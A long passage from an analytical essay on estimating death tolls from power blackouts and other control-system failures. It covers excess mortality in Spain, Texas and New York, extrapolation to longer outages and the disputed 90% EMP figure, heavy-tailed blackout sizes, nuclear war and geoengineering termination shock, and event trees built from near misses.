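log(death rate) = baseline + holidays + temperature + region + day of the week + week of the year + long-term trend

The temperature term covers the previous 21 days, since cold can kill people weeks later. The two researchers fitted three versions of the model, each treating the long-term trend differently. They used each version to predict deaths in every week of 2025 before the blackout, and kept the most accurate one. Their approach was Bayesian, so the result is a probability distribution for the number of excess deaths.

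For Spain they estimated 167 excess deaths over the day of the blackout, April 28, and the next two days, with a 95% interval from 28 to 300. Only 14 of these were on the first day. Some people may have died later from missed care, or some deaths on April 28 may have been recorded a day or two late. For Portugal they found no clear excess over the same three days, with an estimate of 6 deaths and an interval from −65 to 73.

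The two Spanish estimates are close, but they aren't independent, because both studies cover the same few days and use MoMo's data. Their agreement suggests that the total doesn't depend much on the choice of model, though the age pattern may. García-García and colleagues found most of the excess among people aged 65 to 84, while Konstantinoudis and Riou found most of it among people 85 and over, especially women. Small groups also produce odd results. In Portugal, deaths among people 85 and over were 28 below the expected number on the day of the blackout, and the interval excluded zero, though it's hard to believe that the blackout prevented those deaths.

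Over the full week, the estimated excess in Spain fell to 72 deaths, with an interval from −202 to 319. Konstantinoudis and Riou think displacement may explain the drop, but they note that the extra days add noise. The weekly interval includes both zero and 167, so we can't tell from it whether the people who died had only days to live. For the three days, the fairest estimate seems to be between a few dozen and 300 deaths, and even that assumes the blackout caused the excess.

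### Texas and New York

The excess deaths in Texas are much clearer. By December 2021, BuzzFeed News had used newer death data to raise its estimate from 702 to 755, and its interval from 426–978 to 479–1,031. Ariel Karlinsky, an economist who had reviewed the first analysis, later estimated 814 deaths in *Texas Winter Storm & Power-Crisis*, which labels the figure preliminary and gives no interval. His figure lies well inside both BuzzFeed News intervals. All three estimates are about three times the official count.

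The blackout of August 2003 cut off about 55 million people in the northeastern United States and Canada. According to Fox News, the New York City health department attributed six deaths in the city to the blackout, mostly from carbon monoxide. Anderson and Bell (2012), in *Lights out*, used a different design from the Spanish and Texan studies. They included the blackout in a model of the city's deaths from 1987 to 2005 and estimated how much mortality on the blackout days differed from the level predicted by weather, season and long-term trend.

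Anderson and Bell found that accidental deaths rose by 122% (95% interval 28% to 287%) and deaths from disease by 25% (12% to 41%). Together these increases came to about 90 excess deaths: 12 from accidents, 38 from cardiovascular disease, 3 from respiratory disease and 37 from other illnesses. They saw no sign that the blackout had merely brought deaths forward by a few days. In that case mortality should have dipped afterward, but it stayed slightly high for the rest of August.

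### Deaths per million person-hours

These totals describe outages of different sizes and lengths. To compare them, we can divide the deaths by the exposure, the number of people without power times the hours they went without it:

**rate = deaths ÷ (people × hours)**

Spain had 48.6 million people, according to *Blackout in Spain*, a study of the country's emergency medical services. About 55% of the supply was back by 10:55 p.m., a little over ten hours after the collapse, so ten hours is a reasonable average:

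48.6 million × 10 hours = 486 million person-hours

167 ÷ 486 ≈ 0.34 deaths per million person-hours

For Texas, Hobby School of Public Affairs' *The Winter Storm of 2021* provides the hours. In a survey of 1,500 adults in March 2021, 69% had lost power during the week of the storm, for an average of 42 hours. With about 29 million Texans,

29 million × 0.69 × 42 hours ≈ 840 million person-hours

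702 ÷ 840 ≈ 0.84 deaths per million person-hours

New York's exposure is less certain. The city had just over eight million people. The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* says the outage began at 4:10 p.m. on August 14 and full power returned on the evening of August 15, about 28 hours later. Some neighborhoods had power again by early morning, so 8 million people × 28 hours = 224 million person-hours is near the upper limit, and the resulting rate of 0.40 is near the lower limit. If the average outage lasted 20 hours, the rate would be 0.56.

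| Event and study | Million person-hours | Attributed deaths per million | Excess deaths per million | Excess rate across the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain 2025, García-García and colleagues | 486 | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.07 to 0.68 |
| Spain 2025, Konstantinoudis and Riou | 486 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.06 to 0.62 |
| Texas 2021, BuzzFeed News | 840 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.51 to 1.16 |
| New York 2003, Anderson and Bell | up to 224 | 0.03 | 0.40 or more | no interval for the total |

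Dividing deaths by the length of the outage as well as by population removes much of the difference between New York and Spain. New York had about 11 excess deaths per million residents and Spain had 3.4, but the New York outage lasted more than twice as long. The Texas rate is about two and a half times the Spanish rate. The uncertainty intervals for these two rates overlap only slightly, so Texas probably had the higher rate, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

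On attributed deaths, by contrast, the Texas rate is 14 to 20 times the Spanish rate. Part of the reason may be that most of the official Texas deaths were from cold, and certifiers can recognize hypothermia, while a heart attack caused by an outage on a mild April day looks like any other heart attack. For the same reason, no standard multiplier can turn an official count into a full toll. Excess deaths were about 3 times attributed deaths in Texas, 15 times in New York and 15 to 24 times in Spain.

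The intervals in the table cover only the uncertainty in the deaths, but the exposure is uncertain too. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input–Output Methods*, a study of the economic losses from outages, cites an estimate of 227 million customer-hours for Texas. A customer is usually a household or business with its own meter. Assuming 2.5 people per customer, the exposure is 568 million person-hours, which raises the Texas rate from 0.84 to 1.24. Using Karlinsky's 814 deaths with the same exposure would give 1.43. For Spain, an average outage of eight hours instead of ten would raise the rate from 0.34 to 0.43, and 12 hours would lower it to 0.29. The population figure for Spain also includes the islands, which the blackout did not reach, so the true rate is slightly higher than the one in the table.

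Mainland Portugal has about ten million people, so ten hours without power comes to about 100 million person-hours. At the Spanish rate, 34 people would have died. Konstantinoudis and Riou's interval for Portugal runs from −65 to 73, which includes 34. Portugal may have protected its old and sick people better than Spain did, as they suggest, but the country is too small for us to tell from the data.

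### Why some hours without power are deadlier

Temperature probably accounts for much of the gap between Texas and Spain. Spain's blackout came on a mild spring day, while temperatures in large parts of Texas fell below −12 °C and houses without power for heating cooled for a day or more. Besides the hypothermia deaths in Texas, deaths from heart disease rose by more than 200 that week, and deaths from diabetes also jumped. Cold raises the risk of heart attacks even in people who never develop hypothermia.

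Heat can be dangerous too, because fans and air conditioning stop. New York had temperatures above 32 °C on the day its power failed. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found that after Hurricane Irma struck Florida in September 2017, residents of nursing homes that lost power were about 25% more likely to die within a week than residents of homes that kept it. But *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, a study of a 2019 outage around Tokyo, found little effect on deaths. It notes that the same heat is more dangerous early in the summer, before people have adapted to it.

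Old people are at the greatest risk in nearly all these figures. In Texas, 125 of the 161 people who died of cold were 60 or older. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that very old women stood out in Spain partly because they outnumber very old men, and partly because many depend on home nursing or live in care homes.

A power outage can directly cause a medical emergency for people who rely on electric medical equipment. In New York City, 7.6% of households include someone who uses such equipment, and in some neighborhoods nearly 17% do. In the Hobby School's survey, 15% of Texans said the outages had affected a family member whose health depended on electric medical equipment, at home or somewhere such as a dialysis center. A battery or spare oxygen cylinder can cover a short outage, but not one that lasts 42 hours.

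Some people die from what they do to cope. Of the Texans who stayed at home without power, 26% heated their home with a gas oven or cooktop, 8% used a grill or smoker indoors, and 5% brought in an outdoor propane heater. Any of these can fill a room with carbon monoxide. Certifiers can recognize carbon monoxide deaths, so these deaths may make up most of a small official count, as in New York, even where they are a small part of the full toll.

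The length of an outage affects the number of deaths even when the total person-hours are the same. Ten people without power for an hour and one person without it for ten hours both add up to ten person-hours, but only the person without it for ten hours is likely to run out of oxygen or miss a whole dialysis session. Other services also fail as an outage goes on. Almost half of Texans lost running water, for an average of 52 hours. The rates in the table are averages for outages of roughly 10 to 40 hours, so they would probably overestimate the deaths from a one-hour outage and underestimate those from a two-week one.

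### Separating the blackout from the storm

The excess of 702 deaths covers both the storm and the blackout. The storm would have killed some Texans even if the power had stayed on, probably including most of the 22 people who died on the roads and possibly some of those who died of cold.

The BuzzFeed analysts compared Texas with Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, Oklahoma and New Mexico, which were hit by the same storm but had no outages as long and widespread. None of those states showed a similar spike in deaths. In HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout*, Karlinsky argues from this that most of the excess deaths in Texas probably came from the loss of power. The argument is good, but the model predicts deaths less accurately in smaller states, so a modest rise there could have gone unnoticed. Oklahoma and New Mexico also have colder winters than much of Texas,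 so their houses and people may have been better prepared.

A comparison within Texas avoids some of these problems. Downer, Holland and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents*, followed 45,439 long-stay residents of 1,174 Texas nursing homes, 231 of which reported losing power or water. Mortality was falling in both groups of homes, largely because of the new COVID-19 vaccines, so the researchers compared how far it fell in each. Between the month before the storm and a four-week period beginning two weeks after it, the weekly death rate fell by 0.28 percentage points in homes with no outage and by 0.15 points in homes with one. The difference of 0.13 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.23) amounts to about 40 extra deaths over four weeks among the 8,521 residents of the homes with outages.

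These deaths are in addition to the 702, because the study left out the week of the storm and the week after. They suggest the harm continued after the period the BuzzFeed analysts measured, but they do not isolate the effect of losing power. Households that lost both power and water had clearly higher mortality, but those that lost only power did not differ significantly from those that lost neither. Households reported their own outages and did not say how long they lasted.

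Some of the Texas deaths had no single cause. Someone who died in an unheated house might have survived the same cold with the power on, or the same outage in April. To roughly estimate the combined effect, we can apply the Spanish rate to the Texas exposure, which gives 840 × 0.34 ≈ 290 deaths. That might be the toll of an equally large outage in mild weather, if the longer duration made no difference to the rate. The other 400 or so deaths would come from the cold, the greater length of the outage and the two acting together. The uncertainty in the Spanish rate alone would allow anything from about 50 to 520 deaths in mild weather, so this split is only a rough guide.

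The Texas health department has objected that excess mortality is a statistical exercise, whereas its own figure is a count of deaths in which a medical examiner or coroner saw a role for the freeze. Nobody can list the 702 people, and the model could be wrong by hundreds. But the official count also depends on judgment, and its errors are mostly undercounts, because a certifier who never hears about the power cut cannot record it. Karlinsky points out that both figures can be right about the same death, since a person may die of a heart attack that happened because a machine lost power. The excess is the better estimate of how many people died, although the official count is more useful for learning how they died.

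For D, the expected number of deaths per accident, it may not be necessary to separate the storm's share exactly. Severe cold raises the demand for electricity and disables the plants that supply it, so long blackouts are more likely in cold weather than on an average day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that severe cold covers 5% of the year but half of all long blackouts happen during it. If we use the Texas rate for cold weather and the Spanish rate for the rest, weighting by the calendar gives

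0.05 × 0.84 + 0.95 × 0.34 ≈ 0.37 deaths per million person-hours,

while weighting by when the blackouts happen gives

0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.59.

D should be the second figure minus any deaths that the cold would have caused with the power on. An analyst who used the first figure would underestimate the expected deaths by more than a third.

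## Estimating losses larger than any on record

The death rates for Spain, Texas and New York come from actual blackouts. Planners also need to estimate the harm from worse failures, such as a blackout lasting weeks or an air disaster that controllers and pilots avoided. These estimates become less certain the further they go beyond experience, and people can easily mistake the largest possible estimate for the most likely one.

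### The ground stop of November 13, 2026

US air traffic controllers see aircraft by radar and talk to pilots by radio. Both depend on a telecommunications network that a contractor, L3Harris, operates for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). L3Harris has been replacing the network's copper lines with optical fiber. On October 21, 2026, one of its technicians tried and failed to install a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas.

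The technician tried again on Friday, November 13. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, later told Congress that the main fiber line had a fault the technician didn't know about, which kept the router from configuring itself properly. According to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through," which set off a flood of signals over a backup copper line.

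Older equipment on the network became unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. MeriTalk reports that the problem affected 17 of the FAA's 22 en-route centers, which direct aircraft between airports, and several facilities that handle arrivals and departures. The FAA stopped departures nationwide that afternoon. L3Harris blocked network traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where technicians had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. The FAA also switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers, and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. Eastern time.

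About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Controllers brought all of them down safely, using some radio frequencies and radar feeds that kept working throughout. Business Standard reports that at least 827 flights diverted, 670 of which returned to their departure airport. Over three days airlines canceled more than 18,000 flights, disrupting travel for over 1.5 million passengers (The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*).

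Officials and the contractor still disagree about the cause. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blames a misconfigured router that sent data around in a loop, while L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. The estimate of how many people could have died hardly depends on who is right. KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* reports Duffy's explanation that the work went ahead on a busy Friday afternoon because his department had thought the El Dorado site too remote to have much effect on air traffic. The planners had apparently considered where the site was but not what it was connected to.

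### Ceiling, plausible accident and expected loss

The simplest estimate of what could have happened is the number of people in the air. The Watchers' *FAA grounds all departing flights across the US after communications outage* (2026) puts the FAA's daily traffic at more than 44,000 flights and 3 million airline passengers, so

3,000,000 ÷ 44,000 ≈ 68 passengers per flight

3,500 × 68 ≈ 240,000 people

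The true number was probably higher. Long flights, which tend to use larger planes, make up more of the traffic at any given moment than of the day's total because they spend more time in the air. *I don't know what to do* (2026), a news report about a student pilot caught in the shutdown, gives a higher count of about 4,000 aircraft, which would mean roughly 270,000 people.

Both figures are upper limits that assume everyone exposed to the hazard dies. But a network failure on the ground cannot bring down every aircraft, because a plane doesn't need a controller to stay in the air. ABC News' *This redundant aviation safety net helps keep planes safe* reports that pilots who lose contact continue along the last path a controller gave them, try the emergency frequency, and broadcast their position to other aircraft if the silence lasts. A controller at another facility may be able to take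 over. Airliners also carry equipment that shows pilots the planes around them and recommends evasive action if one gets too close. Controllers can also send text messages, and towers can signal with colored lights, according to Chokshi's *Pilots and controllers kept communicating during ground stop of US flights*.

A plausible accident is one that could follow from the failure by a known path. Here, that means one collision or perhaps a few. An Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington in January 2025, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft (FlightGlobal's *NTSB report suggests ATC miscommunication led to close call at Reagan National*). Two average flights would carry about 140 passengers, and two full 180-seat airliners would carry 360.

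Earlier failures near New York suggest how a collision could happen. On April 28, 2025, the controllers directing traffic into Newark lost both radar and radio for 60 to 90 seconds while handling about 15 to 20 flights. *Newark Airport systems outage was ‘most dangerous situation,’ air traffic controller says* (Muntean, Marsh and colleagues, 2025) reports an account by one of these controllers of a previous outage, in which they could not reach a FedEx cargo jet. The jet overshot its approach and flew into the busy airspace over LaGuardia, where only luck had kept other planes out of its way. Jeff Guzzetti, a former accident investigator, told ABC News that the Newark outages had increased the risk of a collision, "but not significantly." The controller and Guzzetti may both be right, because pilots still had their own means of keeping the planes apart when the controllers had almost none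 left.

The expected loss weights each outcome by its probability. To calculate it, an analyst would follow the aircraft through each barrier that remained. These numbers are invented. While the 3,500 aircraft were landing, 100 pairs would have come dangerously close without a controller's help. Controllers with partial radar and radio separate 90 of those pairs. Pilots and their collision-avoidance equipment fail to separate one in 100 of the rest, and one in 50 of those failures ends in a collision that kills 140 people:

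100 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 140 = 0.28 deaths

If radar and radio had failed completely, the expected loss would have been ten times as high, or 2.8 deaths, which is still only about one hundred-thousandth of the ceiling. The multiplication is fairly safe in one respect, because the network fault could not disable the collision-avoidance equipment on board, which gets its information directly from other aircraft. But that equipment gives no evasive instructions below about 300 meters, where the Washington collision happened, so it protects planes least around airports, where traffic is densest.

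Expected loss is also the right way to judge the ground stop. At the average daily rate, about 8,700 more flights would have taken off before 8:15 p.m. With the same invented risk per aircraft, they would have added 0.7 expected deaths, or 7 if radar and radio had failed completely. Grounding them also added some risk, because some stranded passengers rented cars. If 50,000 extra cars each drove 800 kilometers, about 0.3 people would die at the usual US rate of about 0.75 deaths per 100 million vehicle-kilometers. The case for stopping flights was therefore modest if the partial service was going to last, but strong if the service might fail. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026), the FAA knew at the time only that the system was overloaded and that lives would be at risk if it failed.

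### From two days to two weeks

For a blackout, the uncertainty is mostly about time. Texans who lost power in February 2021 went without it for an average of 42 hours, and about 0.8 people died for every million person-hours, by the estimate worked out earlier from excess deaths. If each further hour is as deadly as those, two weeks without power for all 29 million Texans would mean

29 million × 14 × 24 hours ≈ 9,740 million person-hours

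9,740 × 0.8 ≈ 7,800 deaths,

or about 8,000. The uncertainty in the Texas rate alone allows anything from 5,000 to 11,300, and the lower rate from Spain's mild spring day would give 3,300.

The larger problem is the assumption that deaths rise in proportion to exposure. Exposure in this scenario is nearly 12 times what it was in 2021, and conditions worsen between the second day of a blackout and the tenth. Water towers drain and treatment plants stop. Hospitals and nursing homes can run on generators only while fuel is delivered, and deliveries may fail because filling stations need electricity for their pumps. These failures would raise the death rate.

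Other changes would lower the toll. Crews usually restore power to some areas long before others, so the number of people without it falls day by day. People leave for places that have electricity, and aid arrives from outside. The most vulnerable may also die or reach a hospital in the first days, and those who remain would be better able to cope.

An analyst can allow for both by letting the number of people without power, N, and the death rate, r, change over time:

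deaths = ∫ N(t) × r(t) dt

The table applies this to the two-week outage. In the cases where the death rate rises, it climbs steadily from 0.8 to four times that level, an invented figure, by the last day. In the cases where restoration is gradual, power returns at an even pace over the 14 days.

| People without power | Death rate | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 million for 14 days | Constant | 7,800 |
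| All 29 million for 14 days | Rises to four times the initial rate | 19,500 |
| Falls steadily to zero | Constant | 3,900 |
| Falls steadily to zero | Rises to four times the initial rate | 7,800 |

With these numbers the two errors cancel exactly, so the straight line gives the right answer only by coincidence. The errors would not cancel if restoration were slower or the water supply broke down faster. The estimate of 8,000 is therefore a starting point, and a range of 4,000 to 20,000 better reflects what we know.

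The 2,975 excess deaths in Puerto Rico in the five months or so after Hurricane Maria provide a rough check from a much longer outage. If on average half of the island's 3.3 million people were without power, they spent about 5,900 million person-hours without it, and there were 0.5 deaths per million person-hours. That rate is between the Spanish and Texan rates, and it includes people the hurricane killed in other ways. So the death rate doesn't necessarily rise sharply in a long blackout. But Puerto Rico is warm all year, many people there had generators, and the mainland could send fuel, food and repair crews. If the whole mainland lost power, there would be far fewer places to send help from.

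GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a blackout would have to affect around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in losses. At the Texas death rate, such a blackout would also kill about 13,000 people. No cyberattack on a grid has caused even a thousandth of that disruption, but accidental failures have, including the Iberian blackout.

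### The claim that 90% of Americans could die

Members of the US Congress have heard a far higher estimate, that a year-long blackout could kill up to 90% of the population. Members and allies of a commission that Congress set up in 2001 have repeatedly given this warning about electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth that can damage electronics and power equipment across a continent. Their warning is about an attack, but the estimate is of deaths from the blackout, so it would apply equally to an accident that kept the power off for as long.

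Many people trace the 90% figure to a novel. At a U.S. House hearing in July 2008, Representative Roscoe Bartlett described *One Second After*, a then-unpublished novel in which 90% of Americans are dead a year after an EMP attack, and asked whether that was realistic. The commission's chairman, William Graham, replied, "We think that is in the correct range." He reasoned that 10% of the population would be 30 million people, about as many as the country could support as a basically rural economy.

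In *Millions of Americans Could Die*, published in The National Interest, Graham and two allies reject the idea that the warning came from the novel, citing earlier testimony by another commissioner, Lowell Wood. In 2004 Wood told a House committee that the population would shrink to the size that the technology of a century earlier could support, and Bartlett suggested that this might mean a loss of two-thirds. In March 2005 Wood told a Senate subcommittee that an attack might kill 90% of the population. He gave the 90% figure three years before Bartlett brought up the book, which supports their account.

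The figure's earlier date does not show that anyone calculated it. Former CIA director James Woolsey (2015) presented 90% to the Senate as the commission's warning. Power Magazine quotes him citing two estimates, two-thirds and 90%, without a method for either. Graham and Pry (2017) repeated the figure in *North Korea Nuclear EMP Attack*, a statement to a House subcommittee, and their footnote cited only Graham's 2008 exchange with Bartlett.

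All these figures are based on comparisons with past populations. The National Interest article notes that the United States had 50 million people in 1882, when the first electric grid lit New York, and 110 million in 1922, before electricity reached most of the country. A fall from today's 330 million to those levels would be a loss of 85% or 67%. Even by this reasoning, 90% is at the high end.

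The comparison has a deeper weakness, because the number of people a country can feed indefinitely differs from the number who would survive one year. Survivors could draw on stored grain and livestock, import food, and get some generators running. But Americans in 1882 had horses, wood stoves and farming skills that few people have now. Wood pointed out that about 3% of the population feeds the other 97%, using machinery that needs diesel, and that a missed harvest would mean starvation the following winter. The number of survivors could therefore be higher or lower than the historical population.

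A straight-line extrapolation gives a much lower figure. A year without power for 330 million people is 2.9 trillion person-hours, which at the Texas rate would mean 2.3 million deaths, or 0.7% of the population. To reach 90%, the average death rate would have to be nearly 130 times as high as in Texas. The low figure is not credible for a year with no electricity anywhere, because the Texas deaths included none from famine and hardly any from thirst. In the same 2005 testimony, Wood also gave a vaguer estimate, that deaths would run into the tens of millions and perhaps far higher. That seems reasonable for a year with no repairs and no help, but nobody has shown why the toll should be 90% of the population rather than 20%.

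Most critics question whether a year-long blackout could happen at all. The Electric Power Research Institute, which the power industry funds, concluded that the damage from a pulse would be local and quickly repairable. Graham and his allies dismiss that work as industry lobbying. Academic critics have argued that a small nuclear weapon would damage electronics only within a short distance, and Graham and Pry accuse them of miscalculating. This dispute is about the probability of a year-long blackout, P in the basic equation. Resolving it would not settle whether the 90% figure, which is an estimate of D, is right.

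Graham himself told the 2008 hearing that operators restored power within two days in August 2003 because protective equipment had prevented damage. Such equipment also prevented most damage in Spain in 2025. To leave a country without power for a year, a control fault would probably have to destroy large transformers, which take a year or more to replace. The 90% figure is best treated as an upper limit, like the 240,000 people in the air on November 13.

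### Heavy tails

Even without such extreme scenarios, the average toll of a large failure can be hard to estimate. Suppose a type of blackout kills five people in 99 cases out of 100 and 10,000 in the other. The true average is 105 deaths. An analyst with records of 50 such blackouts has a 60% chance of having seen none of the bad ones, and would then estimate the average at five, about a twentieth of the true figure. If the records include one bad blackout, the estimate is about 205, roughly double the true figure. No set of 50 records can give the correct average.

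Blackout sizes behave somewhat like this. They have a heavy tail, which means that a few very large events make up much of the total. Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, analyzed US blackouts from 2002 to 2018. For the 448 that affected at least about 140,000 customers, the sizes fit a power law:

P(more than x customers) = (x ÷ 140,000)^(−α), with α ≈ 1.31

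The exponent α sets how quickly larger events become rarer. When α is 1.31, about one in 20 of these blackouts affects more than 1.4 million customers, and one in 400 affects more than 14 million. Human height has a much thinner tail, and nobody is ten times taller than average. Under the fitted law, the largest 1% of these blackouts account for about a third of all the customers affected.

For a power law with α above 1, the average is α ÷ (α − 1) times the threshold, or about 590,000 customers here. But the estimate of α has a standard error of 0.08, and an α one standard error higher or lower would give an average of 500,000 or 750,000. As α approaches 1, the average grows without limit, and at 1 or below it is infinite. The average of the recorded events then keeps drifting upward as larger ones occur.

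Published values lie on both sides of that line. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, an analysis of power lost in North American blackouts, found an exponent of 1. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) collects values between 1.3 and 2.1 from North America, Europe, China, Norway and New Zealand. Such figures are not always directly comparable, because some researchers fit the probability of each size and others fit the probability of exceeding it. The first method gives an exponent larger by one for the same data.

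Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, measured blackouts by the total time customers spent without power, which is closer to what matters for deaths. At five US utilities they found exponents from 0.71 to 1.44, with three of the five below 1. Because no real blackout is infinite, they assumed a maximum in which every customer loses power for a month. Even with that limit, the records are far too short. One utility has about 134 large events a year and would need 160,000 of them, or about 1,200 years of records, to estimate its average loss with a standard error of 10%.

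The average loss also depends on the assumed maximum, which cannot be checked against data. With that utility's exponent of 0.83, raising the maximum from a month to a year increases the average loss by about 60%, even though blackouts near either maximum would almost never happen.

Ahmad and Dobson's solution is to average the logarithms of the losses instead. A blackout ten times as large then adds only a fixed amount to the total, so 200 large events are enough for a stable result. This works well for tracking whether a utility is improving, but it doesn't give D, because the number of people who die depends on the loss and not on its logarithm. Someone who needs an expected death toll has to extrapolate the tail and state the limit. Ahmad and Dobson defended this approach in an earlier paper, *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025),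 arguing that the costliest possible blackout has probably not happened yet. The extrapolation is uncertain, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that no future loss will exceed the largest on record.

The cause of the heavy tail indicates where it might end. Nesti and colleagues think it comes from the sizes of cities. The populations of US cities follow a power law with an exponent of 1.37, close to the exponent for blackout sizes, and cutting off a huge city causes a huge blackout. In their simulations of the German grid, at least 90% of blackouts involved a single disconnection, not a long chain of small ones. Other researchers attribute the tail to grids operating close to their limits. If the cities are responsible, upgrading the network makes large blackouts somewhat rarer but does not change how their sizes are distributed. Nesti and colleagues therefore suggest spending more on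 local generators and storage, so that people can get through a blackout of a given length.

### Nuclear war after a false warning

A few systems could do far more harm than any blackout. Missile-warning systems use satellites and radar to detect launches, so leaders can decide whether to fire back before the missiles arrive. If a false warning led to a real launch, the toll could range from one city to most of humanity.

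Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*, made the best-known estimate of the upper end of possible losses. They started with the number of nuclear weapons used and the soot from burning cities. They used a climate model to estimate the drop in sunlight, temperature and rainfall, and crop and fishery models to estimate the resulting loss of food. They then calculated how many people each country could still feed two years after the war if international food trade stopped.

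| War | Weapons | Soot (million tons) | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Famine accounts for most of the deaths in every row, mostly in countries that no bomb had hit. So the estimate depends heavily on how much soot rises into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out. *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Reisner and colleagues, 2018) simulated the fires from 100 weapons of 15 kilotons and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause lasting cooling. The two groups disagree about how much there is to burn in a city and how intensely it would burn. If Reisner and colleagues are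 right, the toll of the smallest war falls from hundreds of millions to tens of millions. We can't infer from their result what 4,400 larger weapons would do.

For a war between the United States and Russia, the toll is 360 million without the famine and about 5.7 billion, or 16 times as many, with it. Even the lower figure is far larger than the toll of any disaster on record. These are tolls for a given war, but D for a failure of missile warning is an average over everything that might follow a mistaken launch. Suppose nine such launches in ten killed a million people each and the tenth led to the largest war, with its toll of 5.7 billion. D would be about 570 million, nearly all of it from the one case in ten.

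### A sudden stop to solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight into space, most likely with aircraft spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. Operators would measure the climate and adjust the spraying to keep the temperature near a target, making it a control system of global reach. Nobody has yet deployed it on a scale that would affect global temperature. The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, while carbon dioxide stays for centuries, so if spraying stopped, the warming it had offset would return quickly, an effect called termination shock.

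The harm would depend on how much warming the particles were offsetting. If it was a tenth of a degree, few people would notice. If it was one degree, most of the warming would probably return within a decade or so, several times faster than the planet is warming now. Farmers, cities and wildlife would have much less time to adapt than if it had come gradually.

Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, argued that researchers had studied the consequences of a sudden stop but largely neglected its probability. An interruption does not cause a shock right away. If the particles last a year on average, the share remaining after t years is about e^(−t), so 78% of the cooling effect remains after three months and 37% after a year. The oceans delay the warming further, which leaves months to repair the equipment or replace it. Parker and Irvine concluded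 that if a few powerful countries ran the program together and kept backup aircraft, only the most extreme catastrophes would stop it for long enough to cause a shock.

Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, were less reassured because they worried about extreme catastrophes. A nuclear war or a very severe pandemic could ground the aircraft in every participating country at once. Backup aircraft would do little to help if the same event grounded them too, and the rapid warming would then hit people who were already struggling to grow food and keep order. Both arguments can be right. Cooperation and spare equipment make a shock less likely, but the shocks that still happen would come when people are least able to cope.

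There does not seem to be a standard estimate of how many people a sudden stop would kill. Harding and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality* that cooling the world by one degree in 2080, from 2.5 degrees above the preindustrial level, would prevent more than 400,000 deaths a year from heat and cold. Losing that cooling would bring those deaths back. Their uncertainty range includes the possibility that cooling would increase deaths overall, because fewer people would die of heat but more would die of cold. The figure also compares two stable climates, so it leaves out harm from the speed of the change, such as failed harvests. An analyst could use 400,000 a year as a rough value for heat and cold deaths after a sudden loss of one degree of cooling, but would need a separate estimate for famine deaths, which could be larger.

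## Turning near misses into accident probabilities

The death tolls of a two-week blackout or a nuclear war are estimates of D, the harm done if every barrier fails. Analysts estimate P, the probability that every barrier fails, largely from near misses. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a program that converts near misses into accident probabilities, using diagrams called event trees.

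### Event trees

An event tree starts with an initiating failure and splits at each barrier into one branch for success and one for failure. Every route through the tree ends in a safe state or an accident. The analyst finds the probability of a route by multiplying the probabilities of its branches.

The tank of toxic liquid can serve as an example again, with the same invented numbers. The gauge sticks once every two years, the high-level switch fails one time in 100, and the operator fails to close the inlet valve one time in 10.

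| Route after the gauge sticks | Probability | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Switch stops the pump | 0.99 | Every 2 years |
| Switch fails, operator closes the valve | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 | Every 220 years |
| Switch fails, operator fails, tank overflows | 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 | Every 2,000 years |

The operator's one-in-ten chance of failing applies only when the switch has already failed, so the analyst has to raise it if a single fault can disable both the switch and the alarm.

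Event trees for real plants work the same way but are far larger. The risk model of the Leibstadt nuclear plant in Switzerland covers more than 200 initiating failures and has 309 event trees and over 10,000 pages of documentation (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018, *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*).

### What a real event leaves to chance

When something goes wrong at the tank, the analyst updates the tree by giving each failure that happened a probability of one. Barriers that worked keep their usual chance of failing, because they might not have worked. Multiplying these probabilities along the route to the accident gives the conditional accident probability, the chance that an event of this kind ends in an accident.

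Suppose the gauge sticks and the switch stops the pump. An accident would have required both the switch and the operator to fail, so the conditional accident probability is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If the switch fails and the operator closes the valve, the probability is 0.1, because only the operator could still prevent an overflow. Nobody was hurt in either case, but the second event was 100 times as likely to end in an accident.

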